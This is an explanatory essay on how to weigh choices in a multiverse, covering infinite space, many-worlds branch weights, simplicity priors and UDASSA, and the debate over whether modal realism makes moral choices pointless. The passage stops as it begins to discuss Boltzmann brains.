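# How to decide when a choice affects only a small part of a multiverse

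## What it means for a choice to affect a small part of a multiverse

A multiverse is a reality made of many worlds that do not interact, or barely do. Physicists have proposed several, and in most of them a person has a great many counterparts, who have the same body, memories and plans, and whose surroundings match hers up to some point and then differ. One person's actions change at most a tiny share of such a reality. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether a person should give that fact any weight and how she should add up effects that differ from world to world.

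A woman about to leave for a long walk under a grey sky has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. If she has counterparts who face the same sky and decide as she does, carrying it keeps some of them dry and burdens others with an umbrella they never open, so neither choice is best for all of them. In a single world she would consider how likely rain is, but in a multiverse it rains on some of the walkers and not on others, so she needs to weight the rainy and dry worlds instead. Most of the dispute is about where those weights come from and what they represent.

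### Three kinds of multiverse

The most modest multiverse is ordinary space that never ends. An observer on Earth can see only as far as light has travelled since the big bang, a sphere with a radius of about $4\times10^{26}$ metres. In *Parallel Universes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2003) counted roughly $10^{115}$ slots for a proton in a sphere of that size, each either filled or empty, which makes about $2^{10^{115}}$ possible arrangements. Because that number is finite, every arrangement occurs repeatedly if space is infinite and matter everywhere started from random conditions that cover all the arrangements. Tegmark estimated that the nearest exact copy of any given person is about $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away.

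The evidence for this picture is thinner than Tegmark implied when he called it uncontroversial. Cosmologists test it mainly by measuring the curvature of space, because a positively curved ("closed") universe is finite, while a flat or negatively curved ("open") one is infinite in its simplest form. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) combines that telescope's maps of the microwave background with other data and finds a curvature parameter of 0.0019 ± 0.0015, where zero means flat. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) uses a large survey of galaxies and quasars and reports a mild two-sigma preference for an open universe, though the result is still consistent with a flat one. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that data from the Planck satellite alone had suggested a closed universe instead.

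Even if space is perfectly flat, it could be finite, because flat space can join up with itself as the surface of a doughnut does. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, 2026) reports that three decades of searches have found no definitive sign of this but have excluded only some of the possible shapes. A closed universe is also hard to exclude. The Atacama data put its radius of curvature above 343 billion light-years, or about $3\times10^{27}$ metres, but even a vastly larger closed universe could be too small to contain a second copy of anyone. The assumption that starting conditions were random is also uncertain. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) examines the two best-known arguments for endless repetition and concludes that such repetition does not, strictly speaking, follow from current physics and cosmology. Infinite repeating space is a simple extrapolation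 that fits the data, but nobody has a way to confirm it.

In many-worlds quantum theory, the parts of the multiverse are branches rather than distant regions. Quantum theory describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible outcome of a measurement. On the textbook account, measurement makes the wavefunction collapse to a single outcome. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that it never collapses but divides into branches, one for each outcome, each containing an observer who sees only that outcome. The *branch weight* is the squared amplitude of a branch. If the two outcomes of a measurement have amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, their branch weights are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. Physicists of all interpretations use the Born rule, which says that the probability of an outcome equals its branch weight. But on Everett's account both outcomes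 happen, so it is not obvious what this probability is a probability of.

The argument for believing in the branches is that the equation governing the wavefunction, applied without collapse, has so far passed every test. But the rival interpretations broadly predict the same results, and physicists are divided. In *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (Scientific American, 2025), Elizabeth Gibney reports a survey by the journal *Nature* of more than 1,100 researchers. Many worlds was favoured by 15 per cent, and the Copenhagen interpretation, the textbook view, by 36 per cent. Only 24 per cent thought their own favourite was correct; the others called it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

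When the walker puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent, she is also not claiming that the rainy branches have a combined weight of 0.6. Much of her uncertainty may come from not knowing the current state of the air above her, which could be the same in nearly all the branches. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi says he has no idea how much tomorrow's weather depends on quantum randomness.

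The largest multiverse is Tegmark's own proposal. He makes two assumptions. The first is that the physical world is a mathematical structure, meaning that some structure matches it part for part. The second is that all mathematical structures exist in the same way. If both are true, worlds with entirely different laws are as real as this one. In favour of the first assumption, he cites the surprising usefulness of mathematics in physics. In favour of the second, he points out that it answers the physicist John Wheeler's question of why these equations hold and not others, since all of them hold somewhere. These are philosophical considerations, and no observation bears on them directly. Tegmark ranks this as the most speculative level of his hierarchy, and in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) he grants that parallel universes in general are "as controversial as they are popular".

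### Why counting worlds fails

If there are finitely many worlds, the walker can count those where it rains and those where it doesn't. Counting gives her a *measure*, a rule that assigns each part of the multiverse a share, with the shares adding up to 1. For example, each of a thousand worlds gets a share of one thousandth. This method doesn't work if there are infinitely many worlds.

One difficulty is that the fraction depends on the order of counting. Tegmark illustrates this with the whole numbers. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are even. In alphabetical order, the list begins 1, 10, 100, 1000 and continues through the powers of ten without end, so the even share approaches 100 per cent. Likewise, if there are infinitely many rainy worlds and infinitely many dry ones, the walker can alternate between them and find that half are rainy, or list two rainy worlds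 for each dry one and find that two thirds are. Both lists include every world.

She also cannot give every world the same share. Wei Dai made this point in a forum discussion, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). Suppose there is one world for each integer. If each gets the same positive share, however small, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, the total is zero. A commenter replied that calculus handles such cases by integrating, and an even spread over the points between 0 and 1 does exist. Another commenter observed that those points can be matched one to one with all the numbers on the infinite line, but that this matching makes the even spread uneven. Which shares count as equal therefore depends on how one labels the worlds.

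So the weights have to come from something other than counting. In infinite space, distance is a fairly natural source. We can measure the rainy fraction within larger and larger spheres, and it will approach a fixed value if matter is statistically uniform. Quantum theory supplies branch weights. Mathematical structures have neither distances nor amplitudes between them, and Tegmark calls the problem of weighting them "horrendous".

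### Weighting worlds by simplicity

The usual proposal for that case is to give simpler worlds more weight. The *description length* of a world is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen universal computer, one that can run any program that any other computer can. The *simplicity prior* gives a world of description length $n$ a weight proportional to $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The halving comes from imagining that the computer reads its program from a tape of random coin flips. The chance that the tape begins with a particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$, so a given short program is more likely to come up than a given long one.

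A toy multiverse has three worlds, A, B and C, with invented description lengths far shorter than any real world would need. On the first computer, the lengths are 3, 4 and 6 bits, which gives raw weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64. These add up to 13/64, and dividing each weight by that total gives shares that sum to 1. The second computer has a programming language in which world C is very easy to specify.

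| World | Weather | Bits, first computer | Share | Bits, second computer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rain | 3 | 0.615 | 3 | 0.286 |
| B | dry | 4 | 0.308 | 4 | 0.143 |
| C | dry | 6 | 0.077 | 2 | 0.571 |

Changing only the computer lowers the share of rain from about 62 per cent to about 29 per cent. Defenders of the simplicity prior answer that switching computers changes the weights by at most a constant factor, and that the predictions converge with enough evidence. Matolcsi finds this unconvincing because nobody has unlimited evidence. Some contrived computer has Bigfoot built into its language, so that "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a short program on it. Convergence in the long run doesn't give someone deciding whether to open the door a reason to disregard that computer.

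### Expected utility

Once she has weights, the walker can use the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the *expected utility* of an act $A$ as

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of an outcome given the act, and the utility $U(o)$ is a number for how good the outcome is. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

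The encyclopedia's example is a person deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Suppose the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, with the same probabilities and order of preference. Taking the umbrella then yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Ranking the outcomes is therefore not enough to decide, because the sizes of the gaps between them also matter.

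The decision depends just as much on the weights. With the first set of utilities, the umbrella is worth taking whenever rain has a share above one half. In the three-world example, taking it is worth 5, while leaving it behind is worth about 3.8 with the first computer's weights and about 7.1 with the second's, so whether she should take it depends on the choice of programming language.

### Four readings of the weights

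The formula doesn't specify what the probabilities are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a single world they might be the agent's credences (how strongly she believes things), objective chances, or the credences her evidence warrants. A multiverse adds possibilities, and Dai distinguished four.

Dai took the mainstream view to be that only one possible world is real, and that the walker's 0.6 is her credence that this world is a rainy one. He objected that the choice of which world is real seems arbitrary. Nobody knows anything about the process that made the choice, so there are no grounds for any particular starting weights. Since most possible worlds are lifeless, it would also be remarkable luck that the real one has people in it.

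Suppose instead that all possible worlds are real, and that 0.6 is her credence that she is in a rainy one. Then we don't need to explain why only one world is real. But before she has observed anything, she has no reason to think she is in one world rather than another. That argues for giving every world equal weight, which is impossible if there are infinitely many.

Another view is that some worlds are more real than others, and a world's weight is its degree of reality. People on the forums call this "reality fluid" or "measure". On this view, the weights are facts about the multiverse, independent of what anyone thinks. Dai's complaint about the single real world also applies here, in a modified form, because it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and a person with no observations can't work out how real each one is.

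The remaining possibility is that all worlds are real and the weights express how much the walker cares about each. She gives rainy worlds 0.6 because that is how much she cares about what happens there. Expected utility multiplies each weight by a utility, so a weight can be treated as part of what she values. These weights are also arbitrary, but Dai leaned towards this reading because people may be allowed arbitrary values. He admitted that it might only add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

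A more general complaint underlies these. The starting weights are supposed to represent the total ignorance of someone who has not yet observed anything, yet any definite set of weights contains information. The simplicity prior, for instance, contains the choice of computer, and that choice must have come from somewhere. Dai considered the answer that evolution has built useful starting assumptions into human brains. He replied that evolution can be trusted here only if it works roughly like learning from evidence, in which case it too must have had a starting point. This argument is hard to resist for anyone who wants the weights to follow from ignorance alone. It has less force against someone willing to call some starting points unreasonable, as most people would with the computer that has Bigfoot in its language.

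One commenter asked why any reading was needed if people would act the same way under all of them. Dai answered that they might act differently. Each reading suggests a different way to look for the right weights and a different theory of decision. If the weights are degrees of reality, the walker can be wrong about them even when her beliefs and values are fully consistent with each other, but it is much less clear what her mistake would be if they are degrees of caring. So the first step is to settle what the weights are.

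The share of a multiverse that a choice affects can be extremely small. After a hundred fair quantum coin flips, each sequence of results has a branch weight of about $10^{-30}$. A world that takes 400 bits to describe has a raw weight near $10^{-120}$ under the simplicity prior, and any finite region of an infinite space has a share of exactly zero by volume. The walker's umbrella makes a difference only within shares this small, and she may reasonably ask whether that should change what she does.

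## Does a vast reality make individual choices pointless?

Suppose the walker accepts that she can change only a millionth of reality. A few lines of algebra show that expected utility gives her no reason to conclude that the umbrella, or anything else she does, matters little.

### Why a small share changes nothing by itself

Let $e$ be the share of the multiverse that at least one of her options would affect. Let $V(a)$ be the average value of that part if she takes act $a$, and let $W$ be the average value of everything else, which stays the same whatever she does. The value of the whole is then

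$$T(a) = eV(a) + (1-e)W.$$

For two acts $a$ and $b$, the difference is

$$T(a) - T(b) = e\,[V(a) - V(b)].$$

The term containing $W$ has cancelled out. As long as $e$ is greater than zero, $T(a)$ exceeds $T(b)$ exactly when $V(a)$ exceeds $V(b)$. The best act for the whole multiverse is therefore the one that is best for the part she can affect, however small that part is.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. Let $e$, the share of reality the choice affects, be 0.000001, and let the rest of reality have an average value of 3. Taking the umbrella gives 0.000005 + 2.999997 = 3.000002, and leaving it gives 0.000004 + 2.999997 = 3.000001. The gap has shrunk from 1 to one millionth, but taking the umbrella is still better. If the rest of reality had an average value of −1,000 instead, both totals would fall by the same amount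 and the gap would still be one millionth.

The sense of pointlessness probably comes from ordinary cases in which a small effect is a reason not to bother. Driving across town to save a penny is foolish because the petrol costs more than a penny. But the nuisance of carrying an umbrella and the benefit of staying dry both fall in the same millionth of reality, so they shrink by the same factor and the comparison between them doesn't change.

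### Four ways the result can fail

The derivation makes assumptions, and it fails if any of these is true:

1. The total is the same whatever anyone does, so that no act ranks above any other.
2. $W$ depends on the act. If the rest of reality gets worse whenever her part gets better, her gain could shrink, vanish or turn into a loss.
3. Value is not linear, meaning that the value of the whole is not a weighted sum of the values of its parts. Someone might think, for example, that a second copy of a good life adds less than the first.
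4. The totals are infinite, in which case adding one more good life to an infinite amount of good may leave the amount unchanged.

The best-known argument for indifference relies on a fixed total, which means that one part of reality can improve only if another gets worse. If $V$ rises by 1, then $W$ has to fall by $e/(1-e)$, which is about one millionth in the example. So anyone who claims that the total is fixed and that the walker can improve her own part of reality is also claiming that $W$ depends on what she does.

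### Adams's question

The philosopher David Lewis held that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. He called this view modal realism and defended it in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (Lewis, 1986). On his account, the other worlds exist just as ours does, and nothing in one world can cause anything in another. He thought the word "actual" works like "here", in that the inhabitants of each world use it to refer to their own.

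Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, had already objected to this account of actuality, which Lewis first defended in an earlier paper. We normally think that Henry Kissinger is more real than the Wizard of Oz, not merely more closely related to us. We make the same distinction in our moral judgements. A reader may be moved by a fictional character's sorrows, but does not believe it is bad that evils occur in a world that isn't actual. If those evils are as real as our own, it is hard to say what is wrong with bringing about evils here, "since they will occur in some other possible world anyway". Adams doubted that Lewis's theory could give an ethically satisfying answer.

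Adams made this point in a single paragraph, without mentioning the total amount of good. Lewis put it in terms of that total when he replied. If modal realism is true, the worlds that exist could not have been different, so the total amount of good in them does not depend on anyone's choices. A forum post, *Caring about possible people in far Worlds*, reduces the argument to two premises, that all possible people exist and that nobody can affect what is possible. It concludes that nobody can affect whatever matters morally.

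It is slightly misleading to speak of a total, because infinitely many good and bad lives have no ordinary sum. The philosopher Mark Heller avoided this problem by referring instead to the overall pattern of good and bad. On his account, somebody suffers every ill that a person could suffer, and somebody does every good that a person could do, so no act changes the pattern. Someone who cares only about the pattern would therefore have no reason to prefer one act to another.

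The argument is therefore strongest against someone who believes that all possible lives exist and that she should care about them all equally, wherever they are. Adams used it as a reason to reject the first belief. Someone who is convinced that all possible lives exist has to give up the equal concern, accept the indifference, or find a mistake in the argument.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis gave up the equal concern. *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism* (sordavie, 2004), a philosophy forum post, sets out the objection as a series of premises, the first being that we choose good acts over bad ones to minimise the total amount of evil. Lewis denied this. He argued that wanting to live is an "egocentric" want, which is about oneself and not about life going on somewhere among the worlds. Wanting the whole system of worlds to be a certain way is futile, since the system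 could not have been different. Many people just like you decide each way, and reality as a whole is the same however you decide, "but it still matters to you".

*What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that Lewis used "egocentric" broadly enough to cover unselfish concern for one's family, one's country, or one's planet and its inhabitants. Lewis thought that the problem arose only for a very pure kind of utilitarian, who thinks morality consists in maximising good regardless of where it occurs or who enjoys it. He had little sympathy for that position. "An ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough," he wrote, and he suspected that it was already too universalistic, because it betrayed our particular affections.

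This reply is convincing for self-interested wants. *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell 2005) gives the example of a person who hopes to win a lottery. Knowing that somebody else will win if she doesn't is no comfort to her, because she wants to win it herself. Cresswell finds the same reply strange when applied to morality. In arguments about poverty in distant countries, people sometimes say that we are responsible for our own, but that is a substantive moral claim that some people reject. Anyone who rejects it about countries needs a separate reason to accept it about worlds.

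The obvious reason is that we can help people in distant countries but can't help people in other worlds. But that reason is about what our acts can change, not about partiality. If it is sound, even a pure utilitarian could use it, and Lewis did not need to appeal to particular affections.

### Heller's drowning children

Heller pressed the objection in *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003), using cases that Cresswell quotes at length. In the simplest case, a girl called Righty is drowning, and Roz can easily row out and save her. Nobody else can, and Roz knows all this. Heller says that any metaphysical theory on which Roz may walk on by is plainly wrong.

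Heller then adds a second pair, Lisa and Lefty, on a distant planet. Lefty is drowning too, and only Lisa can save her. Roz and Lisa are in identical brain states before they choose. Each choice begins with an electron in the chooser's brain going into one of two spin states. Spin-up leads to a rescue, and spin-down leads to a drowning. By a law of nature, the two electrons always end up in opposite states, so exactly one child will live. If Roz saves Righty, Lefty drowns, and if Roz doesn't, Lisa saves Lefty. Heller thinks that Roz may therefore have no clear obligation to save Righty.

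On his reading, modal realism puts everyone in Roz's position all the time. Whatever she does, she has a counterpart who does the opposite to a child who matters just as much. In the formula, $W$ falls by enough to cancel the rise in $V$.

Cresswell answers that this misreads modal realism, which is also a theory of what we mean by "possible". On that theory, "my counterpart in another world saves her" means no more than "I could have saved her". So when Roz walks away and says that her counterpart will save the child, she is only saying that she could have saved the child herself, which is why we blame her. If no counterpart saved the child, Roz could not have done so, and nobody could blame her for walking away.

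He also offers an account of obligation on which the difficulty doesn't arise. Roughly, a person ought to do something if, among the worlds open to her, one in which she does it is better than any in which she doesn't. The account compares worlds one at a time without adding up their value, so it makes no difference whether the other worlds are concrete universes or abstract descriptions. Roz ought to row out, because a world in which she does is better than any in which she stays on the bank.

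This reply works only if the other worlds are mere possibilities. Cresswell grants that if they were disconnected parts of the actual world, and together realised every possibility, the hypothesis "would have the moral consequences that the moral argument attributes to it". Quantum branches and distant regions of space would be parts of the actual world. An agent who believes in them can't treat her counterparts as just a way of talking about what she might have done, so she needs a different answer to Heller.

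### Whether the counterpart's act depends on Roz's

Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, disputes an assumption that Adams, Lewis and Heller all seem to share, that Roz's act makes no difference to the total. In Newcomb's problem, a person faces an open box containing a thousand dollars and a closed box containing either a million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A perfectly reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if, and only if, the predictor foresaw that she would take just that box. "One-boxers" take only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is in it. "Two-boxers" take both, arguing that the contents are already settled, so taking both leaves the person a thousand dollars richer in either case.

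Hill argues that Roz's counterpart corresponds to the closed box. Roz's rescue is evidence that her counterpart lets a child drown, but it does not cause that, because neither world can affect the other. The number of children saved across the two worlds is as follows.

| | Counterpart rescues | Counterpart walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Roz rescues | 2 | 1 |
| Roz walks away | 1 | 0 |

Whichever column is the true one, Roz saves one more child by rowing out. Lewis was a two-boxer, so by his own standards he could have said that the rescue improves the whole system of worlds. Hill takes no side on Newcomb's problem. He concludes that Heller's argument fails if two-boxers are right, but is a serious problem for modal realism if one-boxers are right.

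The table has a weakness. If Roz's counterpart is by definition the one who does the opposite, the entries 2 and 0 describe impossible outcomes. Hill responds by extending Lewis's theory of "what would have happened if" to impossible worlds. He argues that in the nearest impossible world where Roz acts differently, her counterpart carries on as before, because any other such world would need an unexplained link between separate worlds. This argument relies on judging which of two impossibilities is closer to the truth, which is very hard to do.

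An agent in an infinite space doesn't need such judgements. Somewhere very far away, a woman much like Roz leaves a child to drown. She would have done so even if Roz had also walked away, because no law connects the two of them as Heller's electrons connect Roz and Lisa. That somebody does the opposite is then a fixed fact about $W$, so it cancels out when Roz compares her options. Justifying indifference requires the stronger claim that somebody does the opposite *if and only if* Roz does the right thing. Exact copies of Roz who reason as she does would more naturally make the same choice, so if their choices count as partly hers, their rescues add to the effect of her own.

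One version of the fixed pattern still holds in an infinite space. If matter there takes every possible arrangement, every kind of life occurs whatever Roz does. But this gives her a reason to be indifferent only if all that matters is which kinds of life occur, not how many lives there are of each kind, and that view is incompatible with linear value.

### The opposite choice in another branch

Many-worlds quantum theory seems to provide the link that an infinite space lacks. Roz and her counterparts in other branches share a single past, and the theory gives some weight to almost anything physically possible. So if Roz rows out, there is very probably a branch in which she stays on the bank. It can seem to follow that she does both whatever she decides, and that deciding is pointless.

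This leaves out how much weight each choice gets. Branches come from quantum events, and the thought "I could do either" is not one. If Roz sees the child, cares about her and has no reason to hesitate, she reasons the same way in nearly all the branches that continue from that moment, and she rescues the child. The exceptions are branches in which some improbable physical accident disrupts her thinking. Suppose these have a combined weight of 0.0001, and that a saved child is worth 10 and a drowned one 0. The average value is then 9.999. If Roz's reasoning instead leads her to walk away in all but a similarly small share of branches, the average is about 0.001. Both outcomes occur in both cases, but their weights are nearly reversed because she deliberates differently.

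Accepting this doesn't require knowing exactly how sensitive brains are to quantum events. Suppose small quantum events do tip close decisions, so that a hesitant Roz rescues the child in 60 per cent of the branches by weight. If thinking about the child for another moment would raise that to 95 per cent, it would raise the average from 6 to 9.5. Roz would have reason to be indifferent only if her reasoning had no influence on the weights.

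The argument does hold when a quantum event makes the choice. Roz could bind herself to a device that measures a particle with two equally weighted outcomes and sends out the boat on only one of them. The child would then live in half of the branches by weight. The average would be 5, and nothing Roz thought afterwards could change it. But binding herself to the device would also be her decision, and rowing out directly would have given nearly 10. In Heller's story of the paired electrons, each woman's choice likewise begins with an electron, and the law that governs the electrons guarantees that one child is saved and one drowns.

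A person in a branching universe may still be unable to refrain completely from anything. If it is physically possible that she will kill someone, then in some branch she does. Nobody could keep a rule against killing in any branch, which is a real difficulty for a morality made up of absolute prohibitions. The difficulty is much smaller for someone who cares about the amount of killing. Killing in branches with a combined weight of 1 per cent is bad, and killing in branches with a combined weight of 10 per cent is ten times worse. Similarly, a careful driver and a drunk one both run some risk of killing a pedestrian, but we don't treat them as equal.

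*Caring about possible people in far Worlds* objects to relying on weights in this way. It argues that what matters morally is some absolute quantity, whereas a decision changes only a ratio, the percentage of a world's successors that turn out one way rather than another. So decisions do not change what matters. One commenter replied that a weight in kilograms is also a ratio, between an object and a standard, and that this causes no philosophical trouble. The author answered that worlds with no shared history have no such standard in common. That may be so, but the branches in which Roz's child lives or dies do share a history. If they amount to some fixed quantity of existence, then raising the share in which the child lives from a tenth to a half also multiplies the absolute quantity by five. The objection has force only where there is no definite total to take percentages of, which may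 be the case across all mathematical structures.

Determinism is no more of a threat to choice in many worlds than in one. The equation governing the wavefunction is deterministic, so the weights of Roz's two choices follow from the state of the universe long before she was born, and she doesn't seem to settle them. But in a single deterministic world, the past would also determine whether she rows out. Many philosophers think choice is compatible with determinism, because the past produces the rescue through her reasoning, and different reasoning would have led to a different result. If they are wrong, her choice is empty whether there is one world or many.

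## Weights as a fact about how real each world is

Roz had a reason to deliberate well because, if she did, the child would drown only in branches with a tiny combined weight. But a child who drowns in one of those branches still loses her whole life, so we need to explain why her death should count for so little in the total. One answer is that there is less of whatever happens in a low-weight branch. On this view, weight is an objective quantity, like mass or population, and an agent who ignores it gets the facts wrong.

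### Measure as an amount of consciousness

Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, defends this view for quantum branches. He takes a branch's measure to be the amount of consciousness in it. A branch with more measure has, in effect, more people in it, so it matters more, on the principle that "the good of the many outweighs the good of the few". A fall in measure is therefore as bad as a fall in the number of people.

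Measure is useful for both prediction and decisions. Someone who doesn't yet know which branch she is in can calculate the probability that she has seen a given outcome by dividing the measure of the people who see it by the total measure. Someone who knows how the wavefunction will evolve knows that every outcome will happen, but she still has a reason to want the better outcomes in the high-measure branches, since more people will then enjoy them. Mallah calls the weights "effective probabilities" because they can be used like probabilities even though nothing is left to chance.

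Mallah's measure is an amount, and the shares used so far come from dividing each amount by the total. The difference matters when an act changes the total. In his example, Bob can inherit a million dollars, or he can split into two identical copies who inherit half a million each. Suppose a life with the million is worth 10 and a life with half of it is worth 8. Splitting lowers the average from 10 to 8 but raises the total from 10 to 16. Mallah thinks most people should prefer to split, unless they see no value in there being more human life. If $u(t)$ is utility per unit of measure at time $t$ and $m(t)$ is the measure at that time, his rule is to maximise

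$$\int u(t)\,m(t)\,dt.$$

Whether value grows in proportion to measure is a further question. The answer also determines how bad it is to survive in only some branches.

The philosopher David Albert invented a deliberately silly rule on which a branch's weight is its squared amplitude multiplied by the agent's body mass. If two branches have equal squared amplitudes, and the agent weighs 60 kilograms in one and 90 in the other, their shares of the total weight are 0.4 and 0.6. Mallah treats this rule as a hypothesis about the world. If heavier bodies contained more consciousness, it would be rational to gain body mass in branches where life is good and to lose it where life is bad. So if the rule is wrong, it is wrong about how much consciousness each branch contains, and someone who followed it would be misinformed but could still be consistent.

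Mallah's account explains why branch weights would matter if they measured consciousness, but its weak point is that it doesn't establish that they do. Mallah assumes that a mind depends only on a physical system's computations, and that the natural way to measure minds is to count them. If two computers each run the same mind and a third runs a different one, the chance of being the first mind is 2/3. On this view, the measure of a branch should come from counting how often the wavefunction carries out the relevant computations there, and if a proper count disagreed with the Born rule, many-worlds theory would be false. Mallah admits that how to do the count is unclear. The walker's thoughts follow the same steps in a branch of weight 0.64 as in a branch of weight 0.36, and nobody has shown that the first contains 1.8 times as much thinking.

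### From worlds to moments

Counting minds also fails when there are infinitely many, as in an endless space or across all mathematical structures. The best-known attempt to give them an objective measure is UDASSA (Universal Distribution plus Absolute Self-Selection Assumption). Wei Dai, who distinguished the four readings of the weights, proposed it on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Hal Finney, a programmer on the same list, set it out in *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) and on a web page, *Summary of UDASSA*.

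The universal distribution is a more careful form of the simplicity prior. Finney defines the measure of any piece of information $x$ as the chance that a universal computer $U$ outputs it when it reads a random program:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum runs over every program $p$ that produces $x$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Short programs contribute most, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the description length of $x$. Finney adds that each extra copy of a thing adds to its weight, because it gives programs another way to produce that thing.

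Under the Absolute Self-Selection Assumption, a person should regard her present *observer-moment* (one observer's experience at one time) as a random draw from all observer-moments, in which those with more measure are more likely to come up. Finney's general principle is that you are more likely to be an object of high measure. He noticed that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, so he compares people only with things of similar nature and complexity. That is sensible, but we have to define an observer before we can use the theory to predict anything.

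The theory weights moments as well as worlds because weighting worlds alone can leave infinite totals. Suppose that for every number $n$ there is a world whose laws take $n$ bits to describe and which contains $4^n$ walkers with umbrellas. Its weight is $2^{-n}$, so the weighted number of walkers in it is $2^{-n}\times4^n=2^n$. That is 1,024 for the ten-bit world and about a million for the twenty-bit world, and the sum over all the worlds is infinite. The total good the umbrellas do to some walkers and the total harm they do to others would both be infinite. A single simple world with endless space would cause the same problem, since it would contain infinitely many walkers.

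UDASSA therefore divides each world's weight among the moments in it, by the same rule. If the world takes $n$ bits to describe, and finding a moment inside it takes a further $k$ bits, the moment has a weight of about $2^{-(n+k)}$. The total is now finite. Each set of directions has to show where it ends, so no complete set can be the beginning of another. If the computer reads its directions from a tape of random coin flips, the tape can therefore begin with only one complete set, and the chances of the different sets add up to at most 1. This means the combined weight of the moments in a world is never more than the weight of the world itself.

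In an imaginary endless row, walkers are numbered from 1. Each walker's address is her number in binary, with zeros added in front, one fewer than the number of binary digits. A computer reading the address can count these zeros to work out how many digits follow. Walker 1 has the address 1, walker 2 has 010 and walker 5 has 00101.

| Walkers | Bits in each address | Share of each walker | Share of the group |
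|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

Each group's share is half the previous group's, and the shares add up to exactly 1 even though the row never ends. But the walkers have unequal weights. Walker 1,000 needs 19 bits, so walker 1 has 262,144 times her weight. A different code would give different figures, but no code could give equal shares to infinitely many walkers or infinitely many worlds.

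Finney also needed to assume that the programs which contribute most to a person's measure have two parts, one that generates a universe and one that locates her in it. He reasoned that a program with all her experiences written directly into it would be far longer. He called this assumption a strong suspicion, and it is reasonable, but a still shorter program might do both jobs with the same bits. Nobody can check, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. Finney thought approximations would be good enough in practice, but nobody has much idea whether the shortest way to locate a real person would use coordinates, nearby landmarks or something no one has thought of.

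### Making room for random results

Quantum experiments create a problem for the simplest form of this theory, in which each program leads to one fixed outcome. A finite program can generate an endless series of results only if the series follows a rule. Almost all endless series of coin flips follow no rule, so they would get no weight. If branches contain endless series of quantum results, all the weight would go to branches where the results look random but come from a short pseudo-random procedure, like the one that shuffles the cards in a computer game. David Matolcsi raised this problem in 2026. He granted that no evidence rules out this possibility but found it suspicious. Similarly, he argued, if the final laws of physics contained a constant with endless digits and no visible pattern, few physicists would conclude that a short program must be generating the digits.

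The repair is to give weight to probability distributions in place of single outcomes. If the distribution $\mu_i$ takes $n_i$ bits to describe, the measure of an outcome is proportional to

$$\sum_i 2^{-n_i}\,\mu_i(x).$$

Suppose "toss a fair coin" takes 20 bits to describe and "always heads" takes 10. Before any tosses, the second has about a thousand times more weight. After 100 tosses, the fair coin has spread its weight of $2^{-20}$ over $2^{100}$ possible sequences, which gives each one $2^{-120}$. But together the sequences still have a weight of $2^{-20}$, however long the tossing continues, so an observer should not be surprised to find herself in one of them. The first tail she sees rules out "always heads". A pseudo-random rule that reproduced all 100 tosses would, for a typical sequence, take about 100 bits to describe.

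Matolcsi acknowledged that the people who first developed UDASSA may have meant this all along. Finney's computer reads an unlimited supply of random bits, and a short program can make it use the later bits as coin tosses.

With the repair, the theory can easily include the Born rule as an instruction to sample branches in proportion to squared amplitude. It does not derive the rule, since it could instead include an instruction to sample in proportion to plain amplitude. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, the Born rule gives the first outcome a share of 36 per cent, while plain amplitudes would give it 0.6/1.4, or 43 per cent. The Born rule is probably simpler, because squared amplitudes still add up to 1 as the wavefunction evolves, whereas plain amplitudes would need rescaling at each moment. But the main reason to believe it, as with any other law of physics, is that experiments agree with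 it.

### Boltzmann brains

UDASSA is most impressive as an answer to a puzzle about minds that form by accident. Many physicists expect the universe to end in a heat death, with matter drifting at random and nothing left to power life. Very rarely, drifting atoms would form a working brain with false memories, called a *Boltzmann brain*, which would then fall apart. If the drifting goes on forever, there will be infinitely many such brains but only finitely many ordinary ones in any finite region. Simple counting implies that the walker is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, that her road does not exist, and that she is about to dissolve.

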